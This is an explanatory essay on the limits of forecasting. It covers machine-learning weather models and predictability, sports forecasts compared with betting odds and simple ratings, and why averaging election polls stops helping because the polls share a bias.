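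The fitted exponents also apply only to forecasts six hours ahead. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, ran the same family of networks out to ten days. The exponent linking computing power to error was furthest from zero at six hours and much closer to zero by day ten. An irreducible error that grows with lead time would have this effect. Suppose it makes up 10 percent of the total error at six hours and 90 percent at ten days (invented figures). Halving the estimation error would then cut the total by 45 percent at six hours and by 5 percent at ten days.

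Forecasts beyond two weeks also face a shortage of data, because an archive with 350,000 hourly snapshots contains only about 40 winters. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an AI model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather and trained a second model on them. Long-range skill rose with the number of artificial years. Such data can reduce estimation error, but they carry over the faults of the model that generated them and add no new facts about the real atmosphere.

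### Starting states fitted to known weather

Lorenz's argument and Zhang and colleagues' experiments put the limit for predicting large weather systems at roughly two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge that limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, where GraphCast forecasts stayed skilful for more than 30 days.

They left GraphCast unchanged and altered the state it started from. For a given date in 2020, they ran it forward two days from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere and measured the error L against what ERA5 shows happened next. Software can trace that error back through every step of a neural network and work out how a small change to each number in the starting state x would affect it. They then updated the state by

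new x = old x − η × ∂L/∂x,

where η sets the size of the adjustment. After up to 100 such rounds they lengthened the forecast by three days and went on adjusting, until it covered 14 days. They did this for 732 start times, two for every day of the year, and extended 61 of them to 32 days with more precise arithmetic.

The adjustments cut the average squared error at ten days by 86 percent, which lowered the RMSE by about 63 percent. All 732 forecasts improved by at least 77 percent. The 61 longer forecasts stayed above the usual 60 percent correlation threshold until day 27.5 and kept some statistically significant skill until day 33. The adjustments were no larger than the typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere.

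Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because every adjustment to the starting state used the weather of the following two weeks or month. The starting state for 1 March already contained information about late March. An ordinary hindcast, which is a forecast made afterwards for a past date, uses only data from before its start date. A football analyst would be doing something similar by revising preseason team ratings after the season until a model reproduced the results. The remaining error therefore doesn't estimate the irreducible error for a forecaster working on 1 March.

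Vonich and Hakim averaged the adjustments over all 732 start times, which leaves the part that does not depend on knowing the later weather for a particular date. Adding this average to each unadjusted starting state reduced the error by 1 to 2 percent over 30 days, but the average itself came from the weather of the same year.

Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting states exist. They argue that if GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from a state close to ERA5's estimate, the atmosphere must be at least that predictable at large scales. This argument depends on the adjustments having corrected mistakes in ERA5's estimate. If they did, the adjusted states should help other good models too. When they gave these states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 percent, on day 4, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast on the same day, and some Pangu-Weather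 forecasts got worse.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather, which accepts only one of the two adjusted snapshots and leaves out some of the adjusted variables. Still, Vonich and Hakim concluded that the adjustments partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. Their earlier study, which covered only the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, had found similar ten-day gains in both models, suggesting that the adjustments were not compensating for GraphCast's faults.

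### Adjusting the model instead

Vonich and Hakim (2026) published a more direct test that November in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They kept the starting state fixed and, again using the known later weather, made a separate small correction to GraphCast's parameters for each of 36 start dates in 2017.

Adjusting the model cut the average error over ten days by 76 percent, adjusting the starting state by 79 percent, and adjusting both by 80 percent. Even changing a part of the model that has only 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004 percent as many as GraphCast has, cut the error at day ten by 71 percent. A large reduction from adjusting the starting state therefore does not show that the original state was wrong, because a slightly altered model can reproduce the known weather about as well from that state.

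The procedure used Pangu-Weather as a check to separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast. At each round, it changed the starting state only if the change improved both models' ten-day forecasts. If the change helped only GraphCast, the procedure adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead.

| Changes allowed to the starting state | Cut in GraphCast's error | Cut in Pangu-Weather's error |
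|---|---|---|
| Any that help GraphCast | 79 percent | 14 percent |
| Only those that help both models | 31 percent | 21 percent |

The average gap between the models fell from 64 percentage points to 10. Applying the parameter corrections to GraphCast as well cut its error by 75 percent, so the check had mostly moved GraphCast's own faults from the starting state to the model.

The 21 and 31 percent figures are the better guide to how much of the error came from the starting state. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, cutting initial error by 20 percent added about one day of lead time, so the implied gain is probably a day or two, far short of two extra weeks. Even these figures may be too high, because both models learned from ERA5 and may share its errors, and because the adjustments still depended on later weather.

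### The missing butterfly effect

Another reason to doubt that GraphCast can reveal the atmosphere's limit is that AI weather models do not reproduce the butterfly effect. In the strict sense meteorologists use, this means that very small errors grow much faster than large ones, which is why Lorenz's limit exists. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather starting states that differed very slightly, and the differences grew at the same modest rate however small they were. In 2026 they repeated the test on models of very different designs, including some that produce random ensembles and one that combines a neural network with physical equations, and none showed the effect. Several had seemed to show it, but the fast growth came from rounding errors in graphics processors and shrank or vanished on ordinary processors.

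*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same gap in four recent probabilistic forecasting models. GraphCast has it too. In Vonich and Hakim's own test, small differences doubled about once a day from day 3 until they stopped growing. Steady doubling puts no fixed limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach, so GraphCast would show no two-week limit whether or not the real atmosphere has one.

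Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to the training data. ERA5 does not resolve individual thunderstorms, and most networks learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. The networks can learn how small, fast processes affect large weather systems on average, but the processes themselves, which make errors grow quickly, are missing from the data.

To test this, they used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that serves as a toy model of the atmosphere. Eight slow variables stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones stand for small-scale processes. They trained networks of the same design on more and less complete data. The network with the coarsest data was trained only on the slow variables, at intervals ten times longer than the simulation's. Its forecasts were accurate, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. The network with complete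 data reproduced the fast error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

They found a similar pattern when they ran each of Pangu-Weather's networks separately. With 24-hour steps, forecasts passed the 60 percent correlation test for 9.3 days and small differences grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, small differences grew almost as fast as in a physics-based model, but forecasts passed the test for only 2.0 days.

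This is an unusual case of more detailed data making forecasts worse. The networks' mistakes in small, fast processes grew and spread to the large-scale weather being forecast.

The researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards, from today's state to yesterday's. Physically, this should be almost impossible, because small differences fade as heat and motion spread out, so reversing the process makes tiny errors grow rapidly. Yet a network trained on ERA5 could usefully reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days back, while the matching forecasts were useful up to 9.1 days ahead. The researchers take this as a sign that the network had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

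### Finer data or more steps?

Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network takes 10 steps to make a ten-day forecast, while its 1-hour network takes 240, and each step adds some error to the input of the next. If these errors are independent and do not grow, the total error rises with the square root of the number of steps, so the 1-hour network's error per step would have to be about a fifth as large to match the 24-hour network. This accumulation alone could explain some of the drop from 9.3 days to 2.0.

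Two observations support that explanation. Pangu-Weather's short-step networks can develop unphysical behaviour near the poles when they run continuously, and the 1-hour network creates more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that part of its rapid error growth at high latitudes reflects such instabilities, but write that "cleanly disentangling the two requires further study". Training also affects errors at longer lead times. These errors fell when Subramanian and colleagues trained their networks on four steps in a row. Pangu-Weather's developers trained each network to make one good step, whereas GraphCast's developers also trained theirs on sequences of up to 12 steps.

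The toy system gives better evidence than Pangu-Weather that the data matter. Networks trained only on the slow variables kept their slow error growth even when they took steps as short as the simulation's own, ten times as many per forecast. In that system, fast error growth required data on the fast variables, and taking more steps was not enough to produce it. The Pangu-Weather comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of taking more steps, because all four networks learned from the same grid and variables, and a shorter interval between snapshots always means more steps.

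### What remains disputed about the limit

Vonich and Hakim first interpreted the missing butterfly effect differently. Their hindcasts matched ERA5's record of the real atmosphere, not another run of GraphCast, so they suggested that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. If so, AI models are right to leave out the fast growth. By November they were less sure. They wrote that the new results raised doubts about their earlier reading of the 30-day hindcasts, and asked, "Where does meaningful shadowing end and overfitting begin?" (Shadowing means staying close to the observed sequence of weather.)

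Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the AI models are wrong about the atmosphere either. Most of what scientists know about fast error growth comes from physics-based simulations, which have faults of their own. Vonich and Hakim's adjustments may instead steer forecasts towards slowly changing patterns such as planet-sized waves, where errors grow more slowly, a possibility that *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) sets out as a theorem. If so, the same procedure should extend skill in other AI models, but so far researchers have tried it only on GraphCast. Estimates of the limit still vary widely. Physics World reports that scientists at the University of Miami and a research institute linked to the US weather agency NOAA think it might be around 129 days.

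Vonich and Hakim say that the adjusted states would have to be checked against independent observations and with more models to show that they are more accurate. Improving actual forecasts would also require a way to find such states without knowing the later weather, which they don't have yet.

According to Dong and Mengaldo (2026) in *S2S-JEPA*, AI models still deteriorate in real forecasts more than two weeks ahead. They blame training that rewards fine detail nobody can predict that far ahead, so they built a model that forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere. Overall, it performs about as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and beats it on several measures in weeks 5 and 6.

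## Sports: how much richer statistics improved predictions of games

Sports forecasters have records of tens of thousands of finished games, with the pre-game betting odds for most of them. The odds reflect nearly everything the public knows about a game, including injuries, recent form and travel. Comparing them with a forecast that uses only one or two facts is therefore a way to measure how much the other facts improve predictions.

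### A simple formula against the betting market

In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), Goel, Reeves and colleagues made this comparison for more than 7,000 games in the National Football League (NFL) and nearly 20,000 in Major League Baseball (MLB). Their baseline gave the home team the same chance in every game, 58 percent in football and 54 percent in baseball, which are the historical shares of home wins. Their win-loss formula added each team's recent record:

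chance that home team A beats team B = b + (R_A − R_B)/2

b is the baseline, and R_A and R_B are the two teams' winning shares over their last 16 games (162 in baseball). If a football team with 12 wins in its last 16 games hosts one with 8, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70 percent. The formula ignores scores, injuries and everything else about the game.

The researchers compared the formula with the Las Vegas betting market and with TradeSports, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a team wins, so the price can be read as a probability. They also tested two kinds of poll. One was Probability Sports, an online contest with cash prizes, whose entrants made 1.4 million forecasts over eight football seasons. For the other, the researchers recruited 100 people a week through a website for odd jobs, paid them three cents per forecast regardless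 of accuracy, and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident.

| Forecast of NFL games | RMSE, final point difference | RMSE, win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Betting markets | 13.3 | 0.46 |
| Probability Sports | 13.4 | 0.47 |
| Win-loss formula | 13.7 | 0.47 |
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | 0.49 |

The last column gives the square roots of the Brier scores, which range from about 0.21 for the markets to 0.24 for the baseline. The three-cent poll also had an RMSE of 0.47, but its probabilities were less well calibrated than the others.

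Goel and colleagues stress that the formula is only 3 percent worse than the markets at predicting the point difference. But that percentage is small because the markets' own errors are large, and their forecasts account for only about 16 percent of the variance in point differences. The markets' error is 1.2 points lower than the baseline's, while the formula's is only 0.8 points lower. The teams' records therefore supplied two thirds of the available improvement, and everything else that bettors know supplied the remaining third.

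The researchers added the identities of the two teams to the Las Vegas forecast to see whether the remaining error came from a mistake that bettors make repeatedly. The RMSE stayed at 13.3, but it would have fallen if bettors habitually overrated a popular team.

A season's worth of new results does not narrow the error either. According to Football Perspective's *We Don't Know Anything and We Never Will*, Las Vegas forecasts from 1988 to 2011 missed the final margin by about 10 points on average in both week 1 and week 17. (An average miss of 10 is consistent with an RMSE of 13.3, which gives extra weight to large misses.) Bettors surely know the teams better in December than in September, but the luck in a single game makes that improvement hard to detect. If luck alone produced an RMSE of 13 points, and bettors misjudged the gap between two teams by 4 points in September and 2 in December,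 the total RMSE would fall only from 13.6 to 13.2, because squared errors add.

Baseball predictions had less room for improvement. The market and the formula both had an RMSE of 0.49, compared with 0.50 for the baseline, which is the score for predicting 50 percent every time. The market separated likely wins from unlikely ones slightly better than the formula did, but the difference was too small to change the rounded RMSE.

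### Skill and luck in a season's record

A team's record is a mixture of skill and luck, and it is possible to estimate how much of each. Suppose every team has a fixed probability of beating an average opponent. Then the variance of winning percentages across a league is

observed variance = skill variance + p(1 − p)/n,

where p is the typical chance of winning, about 0.5, and n is the number of games. The last term is luck, and it shrinks as the season gets longer. Over baseball's 162 games it is 0.25/162, or 0.0015, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.039, or 6.4 wins. A perfectly average team will therefore finish with between 75 and 87 wins about two thirds of the time. Over football's 17 games the luck term is 0.0147, a standard deviation of 0.121, or 2.1 wins.

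Football records contain far more luck, but football teams also differ more in skill. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win*, used betting odds from 2006 to 2016 to estimate the strength of every team in every week in four North American leagues: the NFL, MLB, the National Basketball Association (NBA) and the National Hockey League (NHL). They measure strength in log-odds, and near 50 percent, dividing by four gives the approximate difference in win probability. Combining their figures with the luck term gives the following:

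| League | Games per team | Spread from skill | Spread from luck | Skill's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 82 | 0.165 | 0.055 | 90 percent |
| NFL | 17 | 0.140 | 0.121 | 57 percent |
| MLB | 162 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 57 percent |
| NHL | 82 | 0.062 | 0.055 | 55 percent |

A baseball season has almost ten times as many games as a football season but reveals about as much about which teams are good. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) found a matching result with a simpler model, in which the best team's chance of finishing with the best record is 31 percent in baseball, 30 percent in football, 32 percent in hockey and 45 percent in basketball.

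The share of the variance due to skill is also the weight a forecaster should give to a team's record. The best estimate of a team's strength lies that fraction of the way from the league average to its winning percentage, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. A football team that won 13 of its 17 games should win about 11 of its next 17, on average, if its strength stays the same.

This helps explain why such a crude formula did so well. On these figures, a forecaster should multiply the difference between two football or baseball records by about 0.57, and Goel and colleagues multiplied it by 0.5. Their 0.5 came instead from averaging one team's expected home record with the other's expected away record.

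Even someone who knew every team's strength exactly would often pick the loser. When Lopez and colleagues simulated games on neutral ground between randomly chosen teams, the better team's median chance of winning was 67 percent in basketball, 64 in football, 57 in hockey and 56 in baseball. For the better team to advance as reliably in baseball's playoffs as in basketball's, a 16-team baseball tournament would need a series of about best-of-75 for each matchup.

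All these estimates assume the odds are the true probabilities. Lopez and colleagues found that teams won about as often as the odds implied, but well-calibrated odds can still leave out information, so the real spread in skill may be somewhat wider than the table shows.

### Seventeen seasons of recent odds

*Predictability in Major League Sports* (2026) repeats the comparison on about 40,600 games from the second halves of the 2009 to 2025 seasons. Its simple model is Bradley-Terry, which gives each team a strength π and sets the chance that team i beats team j at π_i/(π_i + π_j). The strengths are those that make the season's results so far most likely. Each cell below gives the share of winners picked, then the Brier score.

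| League | Home advantage only | Bradley-Terry | Betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 57.1%, 0.245 | 65.2%, 0.218 | 69.4%, 0.199 |
| NFL | 54.0%, 0.249 | 63.2%, 0.245 | 69.5%, 0.203 |
| NHL | 54.1%, 0.248 | 57.5%, 0.245 | 60.0%, 0.236 |
| MLB | 53.7%, 0.249 | 56.6%, 0.245 | 58.6%, 0.239 |

In picking winners, the simple model achieves 58 to 66 percent of the betting odds' improvement over home advantage, similar to the 2010 formula. Its football probabilities are much worse, trailing the odds by 0.042 on the Brier score, compared with about 0.01 in 2010.

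The likely reason is that this version of Bradley-Terry lacks three features of the 2010 formula. It ignores home advantage. It starts every season from scratch, although Lopez and colleagues estimate that football teams carry about 69 percent of their strength, relative to the average, into the next season. And it does not shrink records towards the average, which matters most when teams have played few games. Suppose a team with seven wins and one loss hosts a team with two wins and six losses, and both have faced average opponents. The model estimates their strengths as 7 and 1/3, so it gives the home team a 95 percent chance of winning. Shrinking both records by the amount appropriate for eight games, and adding home advantage, gives about 80 percent. If 80 percent is right, the estimation error on that game is about 0.02. The problem is worse for a team with no losses, because the model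 estimates its strength as infinite.

A better simple model closes most of the gap. *Predictability in Major Sports Leagues* (Xia, 2025) compared the odds with FiveThirtyEight's Elo ratings, which rise or fall after each game, for NFL games from 2009 to 2021. The ratings predicted the games almost as well as the odds did. The large gap in the 2026 study is therefore mostly due to its weak simple model, and is poor evidence that detailed information has become more valuable.

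### Did the odds get better?

*Predictability in Major League Sports* reprints similar figures for older games, which the statistician Hal Stern published in 1997. In his football results, for 1988 to 1993, accuracy rose as the forecaster used more data. Always picking the home team was right 58 percent of the time, a model of wins and losses 63 percent, a model that also used the scores 65 percent, and the odds 67 percent.

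| League | Home team, Stern | Odds, Stern | Home team, 2009–2025 | Odds, 2009–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | 58% | 67% | 54% | 69% |
| NBA | 66% | 71% | 57% | 69% |
| MLB | 53% | 55% | 54% | 59% |

Between the two periods, bookmakers and professional gamblers acquired far more data and computing power. In football, the accuracy of the odds rose from about 67 percent to 69 percent. Stekler, Sendor and Verlander (2009), in *Issues in Sports Forecasting*, report about 65 percent for the years in between, 1994 to 2001. In basketball, the odds became slightly less accurate. The 2026 study attributes these differences to chance because they are no larger than the changes from season to season. Stern's basketball and baseball figures also come from a single season each.

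Forecasting may have improved even though accuracy stayed flat, because the games may have become harder to predict. The home team won 66 percent of the basketball games in Stern's data but only 57 percent of the recent ones, so forecasters gained less from home advantage and made up for it some other way. In football, picks based on the odds now beat always picking the home team by about 15 percentage points, up from 9. In basketball, the gap is 12 points, up from 5.

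The 2026 study suggests that greater parity between teams may have cancelled out better forecasting. If the home team wins about half the time, the best possible Brier score is 0.25 minus the variance of the true win probabilities. If the standard deviation of these probabilities across games fell from 0.20 to 0.17, the best possible score would have worsened from 0.210 to 0.221. Forecasters who cut their estimation error from 0.011 to zero over the same period would have scored 0.221 both before and after, so their scores would not show the improvement.

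Testing this would require a measure of the gaps between teams that does not come from the odds. Lopez and colleagues' estimates come from the odds and start only in 2006. They offer some support in hockey, where the seven most dominant team seasons had all occurred by 2008–09, but Stern's table does not cover hockey.

### Where detailed data helped

Richer statistics have made a clearer difference to forecasts of individual players, particularly those with a short record. A basketball player may take only a few dozen three-point shots in half a season, and whether each one goes in depends heavily on luck. It takes about 750 attempts for skill to explain more than half of the variation in three-point percentages.

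Cameras in NBA arenas recorded the ball's position 25 times a second. In *Rao-Blackwellizing Field Goal Percentage*, Daly-Grafstein and Bornn (2018) used 47,631 three-point shots from the 2014–15 season to estimate how the chance of scoring depends on the ball's angle, depth and left-right position as it reaches the hoop. They then credited players with that chance for each shot, instead of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so a well-aimed ball that bounces out still earns most of the credit. They used this measure and others from the first half of the next season to predict 260 players' percentages in the second half.

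| Forecast of second-half three-point percentage | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| First-half percentage | 7.9 |
| First-half percentage, plus ten average shots | 6.9 |
| League average for every player | 6.2 |
| Tracking-based percentage | 5.9 |
| Tracking-based percentage, plus ten average shots | 5.7 |

Assuming that every player shoots equally well gave better predictions than using each player's own record. The researchers shrank players' figures toward the league average by adding ten imaginary shots at that average. They chose ten to suit the tracking-based figure, and the ordinary percentage probably needed many more. The fairest comparison is therefore with the league average, which the tracking-based figure with shrinkage beat by about 8 percent.

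The tracking data helped most early in the season. When less than 30 percent of the games had been played, they gave a better estimate of a player's final percentage than his actual shooting did. They could also show when a slump was bad luck. LeBron James made 30.9 percent of his three-pointers in 2015–16, well below his previous five seasons. His tracking-based figure was 34.7 percent, and he made 36.3 and 36.7 percent in the next two seasons.

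Soccer analysts do something similar with expected goals, which add up the scoring chance of every shot a team takes. In 2015 the analyst Sander IJtsma reported that after only four games, expected goals predicted a team's future results better than its points so far. In *The Replication Project*, McKinley repeated the analysis on more than 17,000 newer games. Expected goals were still the best predictor, but by a smaller margin, and they took eight games to overtake points in Europe's top leagues and seven in North America's.

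Expected goals are a better early signal than the league table, which is a modest achievement. According to The Conversation's *A brief history of statistics in football*, nobody had shown that a model built on expected goals could predict matches better than the Dixon-Coles model, which dates from 1997 and uses only goals. Expected goals capture more information from each match, but they usually ignore who takes the shot, which introduces a bias.

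Baseball has the longest tradition of elaborate player forecasts, and a deliberately simple one, Marcel, to compare them with. Marcel averages a player's last three major-league seasons with more weight on recent ones, shrinks the result towards the league average and adjusts for age. Its creator says in Tangotiger's *Marcel 2012* that it "uses as little intelligence as possible". The Hardball Times' *Evaluating The 2014 Projection Systems* compares Marcel with four elaborate systems on weighted on-base average, a measure of a hitter's value each time he bats. The league average that year was 0.315.

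| Hitters | Marcel's average error | Best elaborate system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0289 | 0.0274 | 5 percent |
| Veterans | 0.0271 | 0.0269 | 1 percent |
| Some experience | 0.0296 | 0.0273 | 8 percent |
| Rookies | 0.0346 | 0.0282 | 18 percent |

The reductions slightly overstate the elaborate systems' advantage, because the best of the four differs from row to row and nobody could have known in advance which it would be. Still, for veterans, the elaborate systems found almost no useful information beyond three seasons of results. For rookies, Marcel had little or nothing to average, while the elaborate systems could draw on minor-league records.

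Results in other years were similar, though the gaps varied. Marcel had the lowest average error of six systems in FanGraphs' *Comparing 2010 Hitter Forecasts Part 1*, but in FanGraphs' *Evaluating 2013 Projections* it trailed the leader on home runs, with an R² of 0.36 against 0.45. Skipping the averaging and shrinkage altogether increased error by far the most. In a comparison by the fantasy-sports site RotoValue, the best and worst systems differed by 0.0023 in RMSE, while the previous year's raw figures had an RMSE higher than the worst system's by more than five times that amount.

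Since 2015, MLB's Statcast system has measured the speed and angle at which each ball leaves the bat. THE BAT X, a forecasting system that uses these measurements, had the lowest error for hitters in FantasyPros' *Most Accurate Fantasy Baseball Projections (2024 Results)* (2025). It did not repeat this in 2025, when FanGraphs' *Reviewing OOPSY's Debut Season* (2025) ranked it second among individual systems for veterans. Its forecasts for rookies were much weaker, perhaps because fewer such measurements exist for the minor leagues. All the systems were close in accuracy, and an average of four of them was more accurate than any single system. Averages of several systems also took the top two places in FantasyPros' *Most Accurate Fantasy Baseball Projections of 2025* (2026).

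Better player forecasts have not produced visibly better odds, partly because most of the players in any game are veterans, for whom the gains are smallest. A team's strength also combines many players, so errors about individuals partly cancel. Better player forecasts therefore make only a small correction to the game forecast, whose error is mostly luck.

Baseball's starting pitcher, who changes from day to day, does seem to matter. Lopez and colleagues predicted the last season in their data from team strengths and home advantage, using only odds from earlier weeks. Their Brier scores matched those of the game-day odds in basketball and football, but in baseball their score was worse, at 0.245 against 0.241. They attribute this gap mainly to the pitchers. If they are right, knowing who will pitch improves predictions nearly as much as knowing team strengths and home advantage, which together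 improve on a coin flip by only 0.005.

### Are games too close to be a fair test?

Leagues try to keep games close. Salary caps stop rich teams from buying all the best players, and drafts give weak teams an early choice of new ones. If most games are near coin flips, even a perfect forecaster cannot do much better than a crude one, and the small gap that Goel and colleagues found may reflect how leagues work more than the value of information.

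To check, they rescored only the football games between a team that had won at least nine of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least nine, which were 37 percent of the total. The baseline's RMSE rose from 14.5 to 15.1 points, while the formula's was 13.5 and the Las Vegas market's was 13.2. The formula's lead over the baseline doubled to 1.6 points, so knowing the teams' records helped more in uneven games. The market's lead over the formula did not grow, so the other information the market used did not help more.

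However, the cut-off for a lopsided game was mild. A team with nine wins hosting a team with seven counts as lopsided, even though the formula gives the home team only a 64 percent chance of winning. The recent data can be used as another check, because team strength varies most in basketball. Bradley-Terry came closest to matching the odds there, achieving about 66 percent of the odds' improvement in picking winners, compared with 58 or 59 percent in the other leagues.

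Film openings are a stronger test because no one tries to make films earn similar amounts. Goel and colleagues predicted the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films released between September 2008 and September 2009. Because revenues ranged from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of dollars, the researchers measured errors in the logarithm of revenue. An RMSE of 0.69 on this scale means a typical forecast is off by a factor of two.

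| Forecast of opening revenue | RMSE (log scale) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of recent films | 1.90 | Factor of 6.7 |
| Number of screens and web searches | 0.69 | Factor of 2.0 |
| Hollywood Stock Exchange | 0.65 | Factor of 1.9 |

Information improved predictions much more for films than for sports, but almost all of the gain still came from two numbers. The two-variable model used only the number of screens on which a film opened and the number of web searches for it in the preceding week. Its improvement over predicting the average was 97 percent as large as that of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a prediction market that uses play money.

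Cinemas presumably give more screens to films that they expect to sell well, and search counts reflect how many people are already interested. Both variables summarise many people's judgements, much as a win-loss record summarises everything that made a team win. A small model can therefore do well because other people have already processed the information, and the film result does not mean that two raw facts would be enough to forecast any outcome.

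Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement of a few percent can be worth a lot to someone who bets on thousands of games. Markets also react quickly. In the 1996 presidential race, the price of a contract on Colin Powell winning the Republican nomination collapsed within minutes of his scheduling a press conference, as traders guessed he would withdraw. The researchers doubt that most decisions need such speed, and suspect that simple methods would come similarly close to markets in politics and business.

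## Elections: why more polls stop helping

Most voters have made up their minds by the last weeks of a campaign, so pollsters can ask them how they will vote, whereas the luck that decides a football game has not happened yet when bettors set the odds. More polls bring an election forecast closer to the result at first, but after about ten polls the gains almost stop, because polls of the same race tend to be wrong in the same direction.

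### What the margin of error covers

A poll of 800 randomly chosen voters will, by chance, include slightly too many or too few supporters of a given candidate. This sampling error follows the same formula as the luck in a team's season record, with interviews in place of games. In a close race, its standard deviation is 1.77 points. The usual margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about ±3.5 points, and a range that wide around the poll's result would contain the true share in 95 percent of such polls. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

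That margin applies to one candidate's share. In a two-candidate race, every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses, so the error in the lead is twice as large, about ±7 points. Some studies of polls measure errors in the share and others measure errors in the lead, so their figures can differ by a factor of two.

The formula assumes that every voter is equally likely to end up in the sample, but more than nine in ten people refuse or ignore election surveys. Pollsters must also guess which of their respondents will vote. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, notes that people are bad at predicting their own behaviour and tend to report what they would like to do. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and education. If they weight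 on the wrong characteristics, interviewing more people in the same way does not correct the error.

### How wrong polls are in practice

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls' total error, measured as the RMSE of a candidate's share of the two-party vote, was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the stated margins of error imply.

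| Office | Polls | RMSE, points | RMSE from sampling alone | Average size of shared bias | Stated 95 percent intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1,646 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 73 percent |
| Governor | 1,079 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 74 percent |
| President | 1,496 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 88 percent |

The shared bias is the error common to all polls of one election. Across the 608 elections these biases roughly cancelled, so the polls did not favour either party in the long run. Averaging more polls of one election does not remove its shared bias, because all the polls share it.

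Voters changing their minds late in the campaign explains little of the error, since polls taken a month before the vote were about as accurate as those taken a week before. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest instead that pollsters miss similar groups, use similar rules for guessing who will vote, and correct for refusals in similar ways. If more young people vote than expected, nearly every poll will be wrong by a similar amount. Presidential polls may be more accurate because turnout is easier to predict in presidential election years.

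The average response rate fell from 36 percent in 1998 to 9 percent in 2012, but the shared bias showed no trend. Perhaps weighting corrected most of the error from refusals but little of the error from turnout, which is harder to fix.

Real errors averaged twice the stated ones in that period, but the ratio is not fixed. In the comments on the blog post *Survey Statistics: Total Margin of Error*, a reader objects that bias does not change with sample size, and one of the 2018 paper's co-authors agrees that treating the factor of two as a general rule is problematic.

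### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose k polls of one race share a bias b, and each also has an independent error of its own with variance v. The expected squared error of their average is

error² = b² + v/k.

Adding polls shrinks only the second term. If the bias is 2 points and each poll samples 800 people, v is 1.77², or 3.1.

| Polls averaged | People interviewed | Error from sampling alone | Error with a shared bias of 2 points |
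|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.77 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 0.88 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 0.56 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 80,000 | 0.18 | 2.01 |

Going from one poll to ten reduces the error by 0.59 points, and the next ninety polls reduce it by another 0.07. A single poll of 80,000 people would be no more accurate than the hundred small polls if it shared their bias.

Real polling averages are probably somewhat worse than this. A bias that averages 2 points in size will be 4 or 5 points in some elections, and RMSE weights large errors more heavily. If the biases follow a bell curve, the RMSE will be about 2.5 points even with an unlimited number of polls.

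Suppose a candidate has 51 percent of the two-party vote in an average of 100 polls. If sampling were the only source of error, that average would be more than five standard deviations above 50 percent, and the candidate would be practically certain to win. With a typical shared bias of 2.5 points, the chance of winning is about 66 percent. The expected Brier score is then 0.23, not much better than the 0.25 for a coin flip, and more polls of the same kind would not improve it.

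The errors are also correlated across races. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between the biases for different offices in the same state. Polling dozens of states therefore gives the errors far fewer than dozens of independent chances to cancel.

### When two million answers are worth four hundred

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng explained in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) why enormous samples can mislead. Let R be 1 for everyone who answers a survey and 0 for everyone else, let Y be 1 for everyone who supports a given candidate and 0 otherwise, and let f be the share of the population that answers. The average of Y among the people who answer is the population average of R × Y, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations,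 and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

survey average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between answering and supporting the candidate, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. The identity is exact for any sample, random or not. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by luck.

Setting the square of this error equal to σ²/n, the squared error expected from a random sample of n people, gives the effective sample size:

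n = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

Suppose 1 percent of American voters, about 2.3 million people, answer a poll, and the correlation ρ between answering and supporting a given candidate is 0.005. That correlation is too small to notice in most data, and Meng estimated one of about this size for Trump voters in a large 2016 survey. The effective sample size is 0.0101/0.000025, or about 400. In a close race, the error is about 2.5 points, while the usual formula would give a margin of ±0.06 points.

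According to the formula, an even larger sample would solve the problem if ρ stayed the same, but ρ usually grows with the sample. In an evenly divided electorate where Republicans are 10 percent less likely than Democrats to answer, 47.4 percent of the people who answer will be Republicans, an error of 2.6 points whether ten thousand people answer or ten million.

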